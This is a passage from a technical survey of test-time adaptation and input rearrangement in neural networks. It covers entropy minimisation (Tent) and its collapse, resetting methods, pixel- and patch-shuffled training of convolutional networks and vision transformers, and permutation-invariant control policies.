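For two classes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. It is 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It recomputes μ and σ from the batch and predicts a class for every picture.
2. It averages the entropy of these predictions.
3. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average, so that γ becomes γ − η ∂H/∂γ, where η sets the size of the step.
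4. It uses the new values for the next batch.

These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. When Wang's team updated all the parameters, the network never did better than the unadapted one.

Confidence can stand in for labels because confident predictions tend to be correct. On distorted pictures from 100 categories, Wang and colleagues found that more confident predictions were wrong less often, and that heavier distortion made the network less confident. On ImageNet-C, Tent lowered the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed averages alone. But confidence is not always a reliable substitute for labels. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

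Tent can improve accuracy even when it adapts only to pictures that the model initially misclassifies. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed all the correctly classified pictures, 45% of the total, from the adaptation data for one kind of noise. Accuracy on separate pictures still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when nothing was removed. They explain the gain by clustering. Lowering the entropy pulls the activations of similar pictures together, and at first these clusters stay close to those of the matching training pictures. A misclassified picture can also help tighten a cluster.

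Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations for noisy and clean pictures. Recomputing the averages moved the noisy activations towards the clean ones, but Tent moved them further from the clean ones and closer to where training with the correct labels would have put them. Tent's effect looks more like re-mapping within a network whose averages the first step has partly corrected, and it does not return the network to its normal internal states.

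### How confidence leads to collapse

A network can also reach zero entropy by giving every picture the same label with complete confidence. Suppose there are two classes, bottle and chair, and only one adjustable number, a shift b that raises the score for bottle on every picture. Let p be the probability of bottle and s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the network favours bottle. Then

dH/ds = −s · p(1 − p),

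so lowering the entropy pushes each s further in the direction it already leans. But all pictures share b, which moves in proportion to the sum of s · p(1 − p) over the batch. Take two bottles with s = 1 and a chair with s = −0.5. Their contributions are 0.197, 0.197 and −0.118, which add up to 0.276, so b rises. This moves the chair, which the network had classified correctly, towards bottle. Once its s passes zero, it pushes b upwards too, and the network ends up calling all three pictures bottles with near certainty.

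Real networks have thousands of scales and shifts and can often find a better solution, but the objective doesn't rule this one out. *ZeroSiam* (2025) notes that minimising entropy raises the highest score whether or not it belongs to the true label. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, traces the failure to the distortion, which merges the clusters of different classes before adaptation starts, so that the objective then reinforces the wrong grouping. In experiments by Geirhos's team, ResNet-152 labelled nearly every very noisy picture a bottle, so it would have started adapting from such a position.

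Entropy is a poor guide to how well an adaptation has worked. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a refinement of Tent, five times on the same blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 every time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

### Long streams and resetting

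Early tests were too short to reveal how often collapse happens. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million pictures in each run. Every picture has two distortions, and over successive pictures one slowly fades out while the other grows. The team chose the distortion strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would score about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a run, so any drop in accuracy comes from the adaptation. The table gives average accuracies in percent. The short stream is a tenth as long and shows the 15 ImageNet-C distortions one after another.

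| Method | Short stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
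| RDumb (ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA performs very well on the short stream but ends up close to guessing on the harder long ones. Recomputing the averages never causes a collapse, because it keeps nothing from earlier batches. RDumb runs ETA but returns the network to its original weights after every 64,000 pictures, and it beats all the more elaborate methods in the table. It works because ETA's accuracy rises quickly and falls slowly. On the distortions reserved for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 pictures, so a reset does little harm.

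Resetting doesn't always help. On the hard stream, one vision transformer, a newer kind of network that relates patches across the whole picture, scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation. Two other methods have improved on resetting at fixed intervals. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) describes a method that varies how strongly it limits changes to the network, and it did better than RDumb at every reset interval tested. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, reset the network only when its predictions had drifted, and gained another two to three percentage points on CCC's medium level.

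Another popular safeguard, a slowly updated teacher, only delays collapse. In a teacher-student method, one copy of the network, the student, learns from the predictions of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, typically combining 99.9% of the teacher's old weights with 0.1% of the student's at each step. After 1,000 steps the original weights make up 37% of the teacher, and after 5,000 less than 1%. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, and the student's average accuracy fell from 27.3% on the single sequence to 7.9%. With a teacher that never changed, it rose from 28.8% to 31.3%. Like resetting, the frozen teacher keeps the network tied to what it learned from labelled data.

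### Gains and losses in recent work

Most vision transformers do not use batch normalisation. They normalise each picture separately, so there are no stored averages to recompute, but there are still scales and shifts for Tent to adjust. Shamsi and colleagues compared a transformer with a ResNet-50 that also normalises each picture separately. They used the strongest ImageNet-C distortions and a less orderly stream than in Tent's original tests. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

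| Distortion | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, Tent | Transformer, unadapted | Transformer, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.9 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 53.4 |
| Snow | 40.4 | 8.9 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Fog | 33.6 | 1.0 | 47.4 | 69.5 |
| Elastic stretching | 18.7 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 60.0 |
| Pixelation | 28.4 | 54.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 30.6 | 21.2 | 29.9 | 53.1 |

The transformer gained far more on average, but its accuracy collapsed on snow. DeYO raised average accuracy to 41.7% for the ResNet and 62.4% for the transformer, though the ResNet still scored only 1.0% on fog. Shamsi's team keep several sets of scales and shifts, make them differ from one another during adaptation, and average the resulting predictions. This adds one to four percentage points to the accuracy of existing methods in most settings.

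Gains are smaller for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures. It classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of written class names. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods under the same conditions. Unadapted CLIP scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 25.5% on distorted ones. The best method on distorted pictures reached 30.9%, while two others scored below 5%. That method hardly helped with sketches and other natural changes of style, where different methods did best.

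Huang's team also examined what produced the gains. Many CLIP methods crop or alter a picture in various ways, keep the versions that give confident predictions, and adjust the model so that its predictions for them agree. In one such method, going from one adjustment step to 20 added about four points but took 15 times as long. Using more altered versions added 3.8 points with a single step, and filtering out the uncertain ones added about three. The number and quality of the versions mattered more than extra optimisation. Carrying updates over from one picture to the next again made the model collapse unless the researchers reset it.

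Slow adaptation can be worse than none when predictions have a deadline. A method that misses half the batches must be twice as accurate on the rest to match a model that doesn't adapt. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods under hard deadlines, penalties for delay and limits on computation. The method that won most often without time limits lost in 211 of 240 timed tests, and no other method won consistently.

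Single pictures are also difficult, because one picture gives little information about the average effect of a distortion. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents OriTTA, a method that avoids batch averages. OriTTA uses the fixed final layer to work out where the activations for each class should lie, then moves the activations of reliable pictures towards that place. It also keeps one picture for each predicted class and resets the network when too many of these start to get the same label. On single pictures from ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 averaged 49.6% accuracy with OriTTA and 24.1% with Tent. In tests of 100 runs on fog, OriTTA never collapsed, while some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of runs.

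Sometimes it is better not to adapt. If every picture in a batch shows a horse, a channel that responds to horses will have a high mean, and subtracting that mean removes the evidence for horses. In the earlier example, a value of 9 normalises to 1.5 when the mean is 6, but to 0 when every picture gives 9. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a network trained on photographs and tested on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the pictures arrived grouped by class, recomputing the averages and combining the predictions for each picture and its mirror image cut accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. Their remedy requires the correct labels of a few pictures, which it uses to decide, batch by batch, whether to trust the adapted network. It scored 51.3%, which avoided the loss but barely improved on the unadapted network.

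### Rearranged pictures and exchanged labels

All these successes involve distortions that leave useful features in place but change their strength. The mathematics suggests that adjusting the normalisation can correct for little else.

Batch normalisation applies the same scale and shift at every position in a channel, so it cannot move values from one position to another. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives an output near zero in a photograph, except at edges. If a fixed rule shuffles the pixels, adjacent pixels no longer come from adjacent parts of the scene, and the output is large almost everywhere. Recomputing the normalisation statistics restores the channel's usual mean and variance, but its large values no longer mark edges.

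Recomputing the mean and deviation does not correct for a photographic negative, even though replacing each pixel value x by 1 − x loses no information. In the example channel, the negative turns z into 8 − z. The value 9 becomes −1, the mean becomes 2 and the deviation stays 2, so the normalised value is −1.5 instead of 1.5. Tent could in principle correct this by reversing the sign of every γ in the first layer, but it would have to move each γ through zero, where the channel carries no information.

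Entropy minimisation adds only a limited kind of flexibility. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ramen*, analysed one small Tent-like step on a single normalisation layer with two classes and *d* uncorrelated features. Afterwards, the share of the total weight that feature *h* receives is

(1 + η Dₕ Mₕ) / (d + η Σ D M),

where Dₕ measures how strongly the feature separates the two classes in the model's own class descriptions, and Mₕ how strongly it varies in the incoming pictures, with uncertain pictures counting more. Suppose there are two features with products D · M of 4 and 1, and η is 0.1. Their shares change from 0.5 each to 0.56 and 0.44. The step turns existing features up or down and creates no new ones. It also explains some of the trouble with mixed distortions: a feature that differs between foggy and noisy pictures varies a lot, so the step may strengthen it although it says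 nothing about the object.

Scales and shifts might still correct for a rearrangement of pixels, because repeated steps in many layers can do more than one step in one layer. Schneider and colleagues cite work in which scales and shifts proved surprisingly powerful even in networks with random weights. The nearest test in ImageNet-C and its smaller relatives is elastic stretching, which moves pixels a short distance. Recomputing the averages left accuracy almost unchanged for stretched ten-category pictures (76.8% before, 76.6% after), while Tent nearly doubled the transformer's accuracy on stretched images. But unlike a full shuffle, stretching keeps most neighbouring pixels together. Wang and colleagues mention learning a spatial correction of the input only as an idea for future work.

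A network can learn that two labels have been exchanged only from some form of feedback about the answers. If the correct answer for every cat becomes "dog" and for every dog "cat", the pictures don't change, so neither do the averages. The entropy doesn't reveal the exchange either, because H adds up the same terms in any order, so 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog has the same entropy as the reverse. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), therefore covers only cases in which the look of the pictures changes but the right answer for each picture stays the same.

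## Pictures whose pixels or patches are rearranged

Suppose someone rearranges the pixels of every photograph in the same way. The results look like coloured noise to people, but the rearrangement can be reversed. Rescaling a trained network's activations cannot move values back to their original positions, so the experiments in this section train networks on shuffled pictures from the start. Some networks lose no accuracy and others lose most of it, depending on what their design assumes about image layout.

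### How a first layer can absorb a shuffle

In a fully connected network, each unit of the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixels. Write the picture as a list x and the weights as a matrix W, so that the layer computes Wx. The shuffle is a matrix too, T, with a single 1 in each row and column, and the network now receives Tx. If the weights change to W′ = WT⁻¹, then

W′(Tx) = WT⁻¹Tx = Wx.

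All later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the ordinary picture. This is input translation without any error.

For example, if a picture has three pixels, (5, 2, 7), a unit with weights (1, −1, 0) outputs 5 − 2 = 3. Shuffling the pixels to (2, 7, 5) changes the output to 2 − 7 = −5. Rearranging the weights in the same way, to (−1, 0, 1), restores the output to −2 + 5 = 3.

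The derivation holds for any invertible matrix T. If the distortion doubles the first pixel's value instead, halving that pixel's weight compensates. The derivation also holds for other models that begin by multiplying their input by trainable weights, including controllers with rearranged sensors and language models with exchanged words. It fails for distortions that are invertible but not linear, such as squaring every brightness value, because multiplying by new weights cannot take the square roots.

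### When training is unaffected too

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, worked out when a distortion leaves the course of training unaffected as well as the best solution. For one example, gradient descent changes the first layer's weights by −ηδxᵀ, where η is the step size, δ is the error signal from the later layers, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. On the shuffled picture the change is −ηδ(Tx)ᵀ = −ηδxᵀTᵀ. For a shuffle, Tᵀ equals T⁻¹. So if W′ = WT⁻¹ before the step, then afterwards

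W′ − ηδ(Tx)ᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)T⁻¹,

and the two networks still match. They go on matching at every later step.

In practice, nobody gives the second network a rearranged copy of the first one's starting weights. But if a program draws all the starting weights independently from the same distribution, the rearranged set is exactly as likely as the original, so the shuffle doesn't change the average result, though individual runs will vary.

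Other distortions need stricter conditions. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) set these out for fully connected networks in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* All three conditions in each row of the table must hold.

| Distortion of the input list | Starting weights of the first layer | Training method | Penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Independent, from one distribution | Gradient descent, or Adam and similar methods | Sum of squares or of absolute values |
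| Rotation of the whole list | Independent, from one normal distribution | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Sum of squares |
| Any invertible matrix | All zero | Newton's method | None |

Adam, a popular training method, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Shuffling the pixels keeps each pixel's values together, so these separate adjustments do no harm, but a rotation mixes values from different pixels and changes which values share a weight. Even doubling one pixel's values disrupts plain gradient descent. The pixel then needs only half its former weight, and that weight moves in steps twice as large, so the network learns about the pixel four times as fast.

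The condition on starting weights also rules out a network already trained on ordinary pictures, because training has fitted each weight to a particular place and the weights are no longer interchangeable. The weights WT⁻¹ would still undo the shuffle perfectly, but fine-tuning starts from the trained weights W, which produce nonsense on shuffled pictures.

A fully connected network has no built-in information about layout, so it can learn equally well from shuffled pictures without discovering how they were originally arranged. The same lack of information means it needs more examples to learn from ordinary pictures than a convolutional network does. Li and colleagues proved such a gap for a task in which a network must decide whether the first or second half of *d* numbers has the larger sum of squares. A small convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples, however large *d* is,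 while a fully connected network trained by gradient descent needs a number that grows with *d*².

Brugiapaglia's team showed the same weakness in networks trained to accept doubled letters such as AA and reject pairs such as AG. The training data contained neither Y nor Z. When each letter had its own input, the networks rated YY no higher than YZ. Swapping Y and Z in the second position would have left the training data unchanged, so the networks had no basis for telling YY from YZ. They generalised partly when each letter switched on three of 26 shared inputs.

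### Why convolutional networks suffer

A convolutional network uses the same small filters everywhere, so its first-layer matrix W consists mostly of zeros, with the same few weights repeated for each neighbourhood. A fully connected network can adapt by replacing W with WT⁻¹, but a convolutional layer cannot, because WT⁻¹ scatters those weights across the whole picture.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained both kinds of network on three sets of small pictures, once in normal form and once with the pixels of every picture shuffled in the same way. The table gives the best accuracies in percent.

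| Pictures | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Clothing | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

On shuffled pictures, the convolutional network lost its advantage and did slightly worse than the model it was compared with. Accuracy on digits fell little because they are centred and alike, so single pixels already provide much of the information needed to identify them. With photographs, the network trained on shuffled pictures still did best on ships and cars and still confused cats with dogs more than any other pair. Ivan also found that removing colour lowered accuracy much more after shuffling, which suggests that the network relied heavily on colour once shapes were lost. Filters that sampled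 pixels farther apart raised the accuracy on shuffled photographs to 62%.

Some designs can compensate for certain shuffles but not others. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network that cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies every patch by the same matrix. Further layers combine the patches, with separate weights for each position. The shared matrix can compensate for a shuffle inside the patches if it is the same for every patch, and the position weights can compensate for a new order of patches. As expected, when researchers applied both changes, the network learned as well as it did from unshuffled pictures. When they shuffled pixels across the whole picture, its accuracy fell by about 45%, compared with about 75% for a ResNet-50. Each patch now held a different mixture of pixels from all over the picture, so no single matrix could undo the shuffle for every patch.

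This property helps models classify pictures that their owners have scrambled for privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using ConvMixer with Adaptive Permutation Matrix* (2022), the patch layer learns to compensate for shuffled pixels, and an extra trainable matrix reduces the effect of moving whole blocks.

### Patches and position embeddings

The vision transformer also starts from patches. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches in 14 rows and 14 columns. One shared matrix E turns each patch xᵢ into an embedding, and the network adds a position embedding pᵢ, a list of trainable numbers that belongs to the patch's place in the sequence:

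zᵢ = xᵢE + pᵢ.

The patches then exchange information through attention. For each patch, the network compares its activation with those of all the others, turns the results into percentages, and averages the patches' contents, weighted by these percentages. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) prove in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* that rearranging the patches only rearranges the results. Without the pᵢ, then, the network would process its patches as an unordered collection.

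A transformer can undo any fixed shuffle of whole patches by rearranging its position embeddings. If a patch moves from place 3 to place 90, the embedding at place 3 has to move to place 90 too. The sums zᵢ are then the same as before but in a different order, which doesn't affect attention. Position embeddings start out random, so a network trained on shuffled patches from the beginning doesn't have to rearrange them. Kutscher's team trained transformers with six patch orders, including a spiral and a zigzag, and accuracy was about the same with each. The order did matter for networks that save computation by limiting attention or reading patches in sequence. One of them, Transformer-XL, lost 6.4 percentage points of accuracy with the spiral.

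Moving single pixels has a different effect, because E is the same for all patches. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by swapping pairs of pixels in ImageNet pictures before cutting them into patches. Each network was trained and tested with one fixed set of swaps.

| Pairs swapped | Share of all pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
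| 0 | 0% | 82.8% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 82.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 39.9% | 80.5% |
| 20,000 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6% |

Most of the loss comes between 20,000 and 25,000 swaps. After 20,000 swaps, each patch still has on average about 52 of its 256 pixels in the right place, perhaps enough for a rough version of the original patch. After 25,000, it has about one. Swapping distant pixels also did more harm than swapping nearby ones.

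Nguyen's team showed that a transformer does not need neighbouring pixels to be grouped in the same token. When they made every pixel a separate token with a trainable position embedding, accuracy on small pictures from 100 categories rose to 86.4%, from 83.7% with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. This network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so a fixed pixel shuffle would only relabel its positions. The team therefore suspects that shuffled patches do badly because the shared weights no longer suit every patch. The algebra supports this, since each scrambled patch would need its own version of E. Using single pixels requires more computation, because an ordinary ImageNet picture has 50,176 of them and attention compares every pair.

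*Perceiver* (2021) tested a transformer-like network that works on single pixels. It scored 78.0% on ImageNet whether or not the pixels were shuffled, while shuffling reduced a ResNet-50's score from 73.5% to 39.4% and a vision transformer's from 76.7% to 61.7%. But the researchers labeled each pixel with its original coordinates before shuffling, so the network did not have to discover the layout. A version that had to learn its own position embeddings scored 70.9% with or without the shuffle, though this version was also simpler because the full one trained unstably.

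### How position embeddings recover the layout

Position embeddings start with no information about rows and columns, but after training, patches that are close together have similar position embeddings. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) compressed the position embeddings of two image-and-text models to two dimensions, and distinct rows and columns appeared. *Long Range Arena* (2020) shows the same tendency for single pixels in small greyscale pictures, more strongly vertically than horizontally. That network also had a separate embedding for each brightness level, and similar levels ended up with similar embeddings, although not in perfect order.

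A network could classify pictures well without any of this, so its emergence needs an explanation. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved that gradient descent produces it in a simplified case. Their artificial pictures consist of patches in fixed groups of equal size. Each patch contains a feature with a plus sign, the same feature with a minus sign, or only noise. In one group, chosen anew for each picture, all patches have the same sign, and this sign is the correct answer. In the other groups the signs are random. With four groups of three, a picture might be

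(+ + +) (− − 0) (− 0 −) (0 − 0).

The answer is plus, because the first group is the only one whose patches all have the same sign. Finding this answer means comparing patches within their groups, since the whole picture has five minuses and only three pluses.

The proof follows training through three stages. The network first learns which feature matters, but can only count. Its errors then increase attention between patches in the same group much faster than attention between groups. Once attention distinguishes the groups, the network strengthens its response to the feature until almost no errors remain. At the end, each patch attends most strongly to exactly the members of its own group. The patches in a group need not be neighbours in the picture, so the result also covers shuffled patches.

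The assumptions are strong. The network has one layer, its attention depends only on position, and training adjusts the attention strengths directly instead of the embeddings behind them. Real photographs don't divide into separate groups with one feature each. Jelassi and colleagues also show that some transformers solve the same task with embeddings that don't reflect the groups at all. When they filled the patches with random numbers and let a small convolutional network determine the labels, a transformer learned the task, but its position embeddings still looked random. So the structure has to be in the pictures themselves, not only in the rule that assigns the labels.

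An experiment with real photographs gives the most direct evidence that a network can recover a hidden layout. Researchers cut pictures from 100 categories into squares of 2 × 2 pixels, shuffled the squares in one fixed way, and trained a transformer with patches of the same size. It did as well as on normal pictures, while two convolutional networks did much worse. The similarities between the transformer's position embeddings looked scattered until the researchers applied the reverse of the shuffle to them, which revealed compact neighbourhoods. The transformer had learned which squares came from adjacent parts of the scene, although they were never adjacent in its input.

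Equal accuracy alone would have been weak evidence that the network had recovered the layout. In the experiments by Nguyen's team, removing position embeddings lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.2%, so a network can classify most photographs without knowing how the patches fit together. The benefit of recovering the layout should be clearer on new tasks. Jelassi and colleagues proved that, in the simplified case, a network that has learned the groups can learn a new feature from very few examples while keeping its attention fixed, whereas a method that doesn't know the groups needs many more.

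### A stable link between position and place

Recovering the layout depends on the shuffle staying the same. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, tested this by giving small transformers a new random shuffle of patches at every training step while the position embeddings stayed in place. The embedding for the top left corner might accompany a patch of sky in one step and a patch of grass from the bottom edge in the next.

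To measure spatial structure, Mannes took every pair of patches and compared the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of their activations with the distance Dᵢⱼ between them, counted in rows plus columns. The measure is the rank correlation

SSDC = ρ(Sᵢⱼ, −Dᵢⱼ).

The score is near 1 when closer patches consistently have more similar activations, and near 0 when distance makes no difference. A high score doesn't prove that a network has learned anything about position, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Even untrained networks without position embeddings scored between 0.57 and 0.64. Mannes therefore shuffled the patches again during testing but left the position information in place, so any remaining similarity between neighbouring places had to come from position rather than from what the patches showed.

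In this test, the spatial structure collapsed to nearly zero in networks without position embeddings, while networks trained with a stable order kept much of it. Networks trained with a new shuffle at every step also had position embeddings, but their structure collapsed just as completely. Mannes concludes that a network needs a consistent link between a patch's index in the sequence and its place in the picture before it can organise its activations by position. This makes sense because, under constant reshuffling, no two positions hold neighbouring patches more often than any other two, so training does not push their embeddings to be similar. A fixed shuffle changes which positions hold neighbouring patches but keeps those positions the same throughout training.

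The networks with a stable link also lost less accuracy on damaged pictures. Under severe JPEG compression, those with learned position embeddings lost about 43% of their accuracy, while those without embeddings and those with the changing shuffle lost about 66%. Shrinking the learned embeddings to 40% of their size removed the position-based structure and raised the accuracy loss to 63%. But shrinking them also changes the input to every later layer, so this test does not show that removing the spatial structure caused the larger loss. Mannes used only small networks trained on 100 categories.

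A follow-up on larger, widely used models gives stronger evidence that networks use the layout they have learned. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In a standard transformer, about 20 of 3,840 features encoded position, most of them representing a band of one or two rows or columns. Removing the row features made it much harder for a probe to read a patch's row but hardly affected how well it could read the column. Swapping the position features between patches, without changing the picture, lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 24 to 31 percentage points.

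That is far more than the 1.6 points Nguyen's team lost by training without position embeddings. A network can learn to work without position information, but it relies heavily on that information once it has learned to use it. These interventions used ordinary pictures, so they don't show whether a network trained on shuffled patches relies as heavily on the layout it recovers.

Many recent vision transformers replace learned position embeddings with rotary encodings, which rotate parts of the activations inside attention by angles that depend on each patch's row and column. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable position features in these models. When they switched off the rotations in the first six layers, the later layers rebuilt between 50% and 71% of the lost spatial structure. But the designers fix the angles in advance, so a fixed shuffle of patches would give such a network the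 wrong coordinates, and it has no position embeddings to correct them.

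## Control systems whose sensors are rearranged

Unlike an image classifier, a robot or a game-playing program takes actions that change what input it receives next. If a robot bends its left front knee and the seventeenth number in its input changes, that number probably measures the left front knee, wherever that measurement appeared in the list before. A system that acts can therefore infer a distortion from the effects of its own movements, without labels or retraining. Held and Freedman's prism experiment suggests that people rely on similar evidence from their own movements.

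A policy is the trained function that turns a system's readings into actions. Ordinary policies fail if the order of their readings changes after training, but Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built policies that keep working when this happens.

### How the order drops out

In their design, each reading goes to its own small network, and all these networks have identical weights. The network for channel *i* receives the reading oᵢ and the policy's previous action. It produces a value vᵢ, which passes the reading on, and a key kᵢ, which describes what kind of signal the channel carries. Attention then pools the messages using a fixed set of queries qⱼ. Leaving out some trained matrices and a constant, the result for each query is

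mⱼ = Σᵢ σ(qⱼ · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where σ turns each match between query and key into a weight. Suppose three channels have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 and readings of 4, 10 and 20. The sum is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If the channels arrive in reverse order, it is −2 + 2 + 2, which is still 2. The rest of the policy receives only these sums, so the order cannot affect it. The formula also works for any number of channels.

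An ordinary policy identifies a reading's sensor by the reading's place in the list, but here the key has to identify it. If the key depended only on the current reading, a speed of 0.3 and an angle of 0.3 would get the same weight, so the key network also uses the channel's recent readings. Recent readings may not be enough on a legged robot, where many joints have the same range and move in similar ways. The previous action helps distinguish them because each joint responds to different commands.

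The design therefore combines two abilities. The sum ignores order, while the keys work out which channel is which.

### Reshuffled inputs in four tasks

In the simplest task, a cart moves back and forth to swing up a pole and balance it. The policy receives five readings: the cart's position and speed, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's speed of rotation. Tang and Ha trained the policy with these readings in a fixed order. The table gives average scores over 1,000 test episodes.

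| Policy | Original order | Shuffled | Every reading twice | Five readings and five channels of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on 5 inputs | 593 | 38 | not possible | not possible |
| Ordinary, trained on 10 inputs | not possible | not possible | 593 | 137 |
| With pooled messages, trained on 5 inputs | 472 | 471 | 471 | 461 |

The new policy scored about a fifth lower than the ordinary one on unshuffled inputs, which Tang and Ha attribute to the time it needs to identify its channels. For the tests with ten inputs, they halved the pooled output by hand to allow for the extra messages, so the policy did not adjust to the additional inputs entirely by itself.

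A linear probe trained to recover the original five inputs from the pooled output explained 62% of the variation in the cart's speed and 55% in the pole's speed of rotation. It explained only 35% in the cart's position and 23% in the sine of the angle. The policy evidently keeps part of the information in a form that a linear probe can read.

The other tasks were controlling a simulated four-legged robot with 28 sensor readings, playing Pong with the screen cut into 196 patches, and playing a racing game with 256 patches. Shuffling the robot's readings reduced an ordinary policy's score from 2,700 to 232, while the new design scored 2,576 on shuffled readings. In Pong, a policy trained to copy an ordinary player reached the perfect score of 21 on shuffled screens.

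In a harder test, Tang and Ha changed the order repeatedly during an episode:

| New order | Cart and pole | Walking robot | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

The policies ignore the order of their inputs, but reshuffling still hurts performance because each key also depends on past inputs. Just after a reshuffle, each small network combines the history of one channel with new readings from another. The walking robot and the car recovered quickly, but the pole probably falls when the policy briefly misreads it.

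The racing policy also learned to steer left and right on straight roads. Its keys came from differences between successive frames, and Tang and Ha suspect that the constant steering made those differences more informative. They smoothed the pooled output over time to stop this behavior.

### Ignoring an order and working it out

Ignoring patch order does harm when position carries information. The Pong policy uses only the last four frames, and its patches are not labeled with their screen positions. If the ball's recent path shifts by exactly one patch width across a plain background and nothing else changes, the policy receives the same collection of patches and must produce the same output. Tang and Ha describe their layer as building a grid from the unordered patches, but that grid cannot always match the real screen. The perfect score is therefore another case of good performance without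 full recovery of the layout.

Researchers can tell whether a policy ignores the order of its sensors or works it out by measuring performance just after the order changes. A policy that ignores the order shows no drop, while one that works it out does worse at first and then recovers. Researchers can also remove the policy's memory and its record of previous actions, which should disable only the ability to work out the order. The most convincing test is a task that no policy can solve by ignoring the distortion.

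When actions are rearranged, a policy has to know which command moves it left. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a transformer in a simulated dark room where the goal was always in one corner but the effects of the actions were permuted. The transformer had to infer from its history what each action did. Given 100 recorded steps, it found the best policy for all 20 permutations held out of its training. Without a recording, it did almost as well after one episode of its own.

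Tang and Ha's policies cannot handle rearranged actions, which Tang and Ha say would require feedback from the environment, including rewards. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that uses rewards and was trained only on the original order. During testing, it learned new orders of both sensor readings and actions, with no loss of performance on three control tasks. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt, although it also had a memory.

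*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to requiring an agent to recover a hidden layout. The agent moves smoothly over a grid, but a hidden permutation swaps the cells' labels, so its reported position jumps whenever it crosses into another cell. It must also find the cell that gives the highest reward. Pooling does not help, because the two position numbers arrive in the right order and only their values are scrambled. The agent has to learn from its movements which labels belong to neighbouring cells. It could still find the best cell by wandering and then stay there, so a quick return to that cell in a later episode would be better evidence that it had recovered the grid.

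### Estimating hidden conditions from movement

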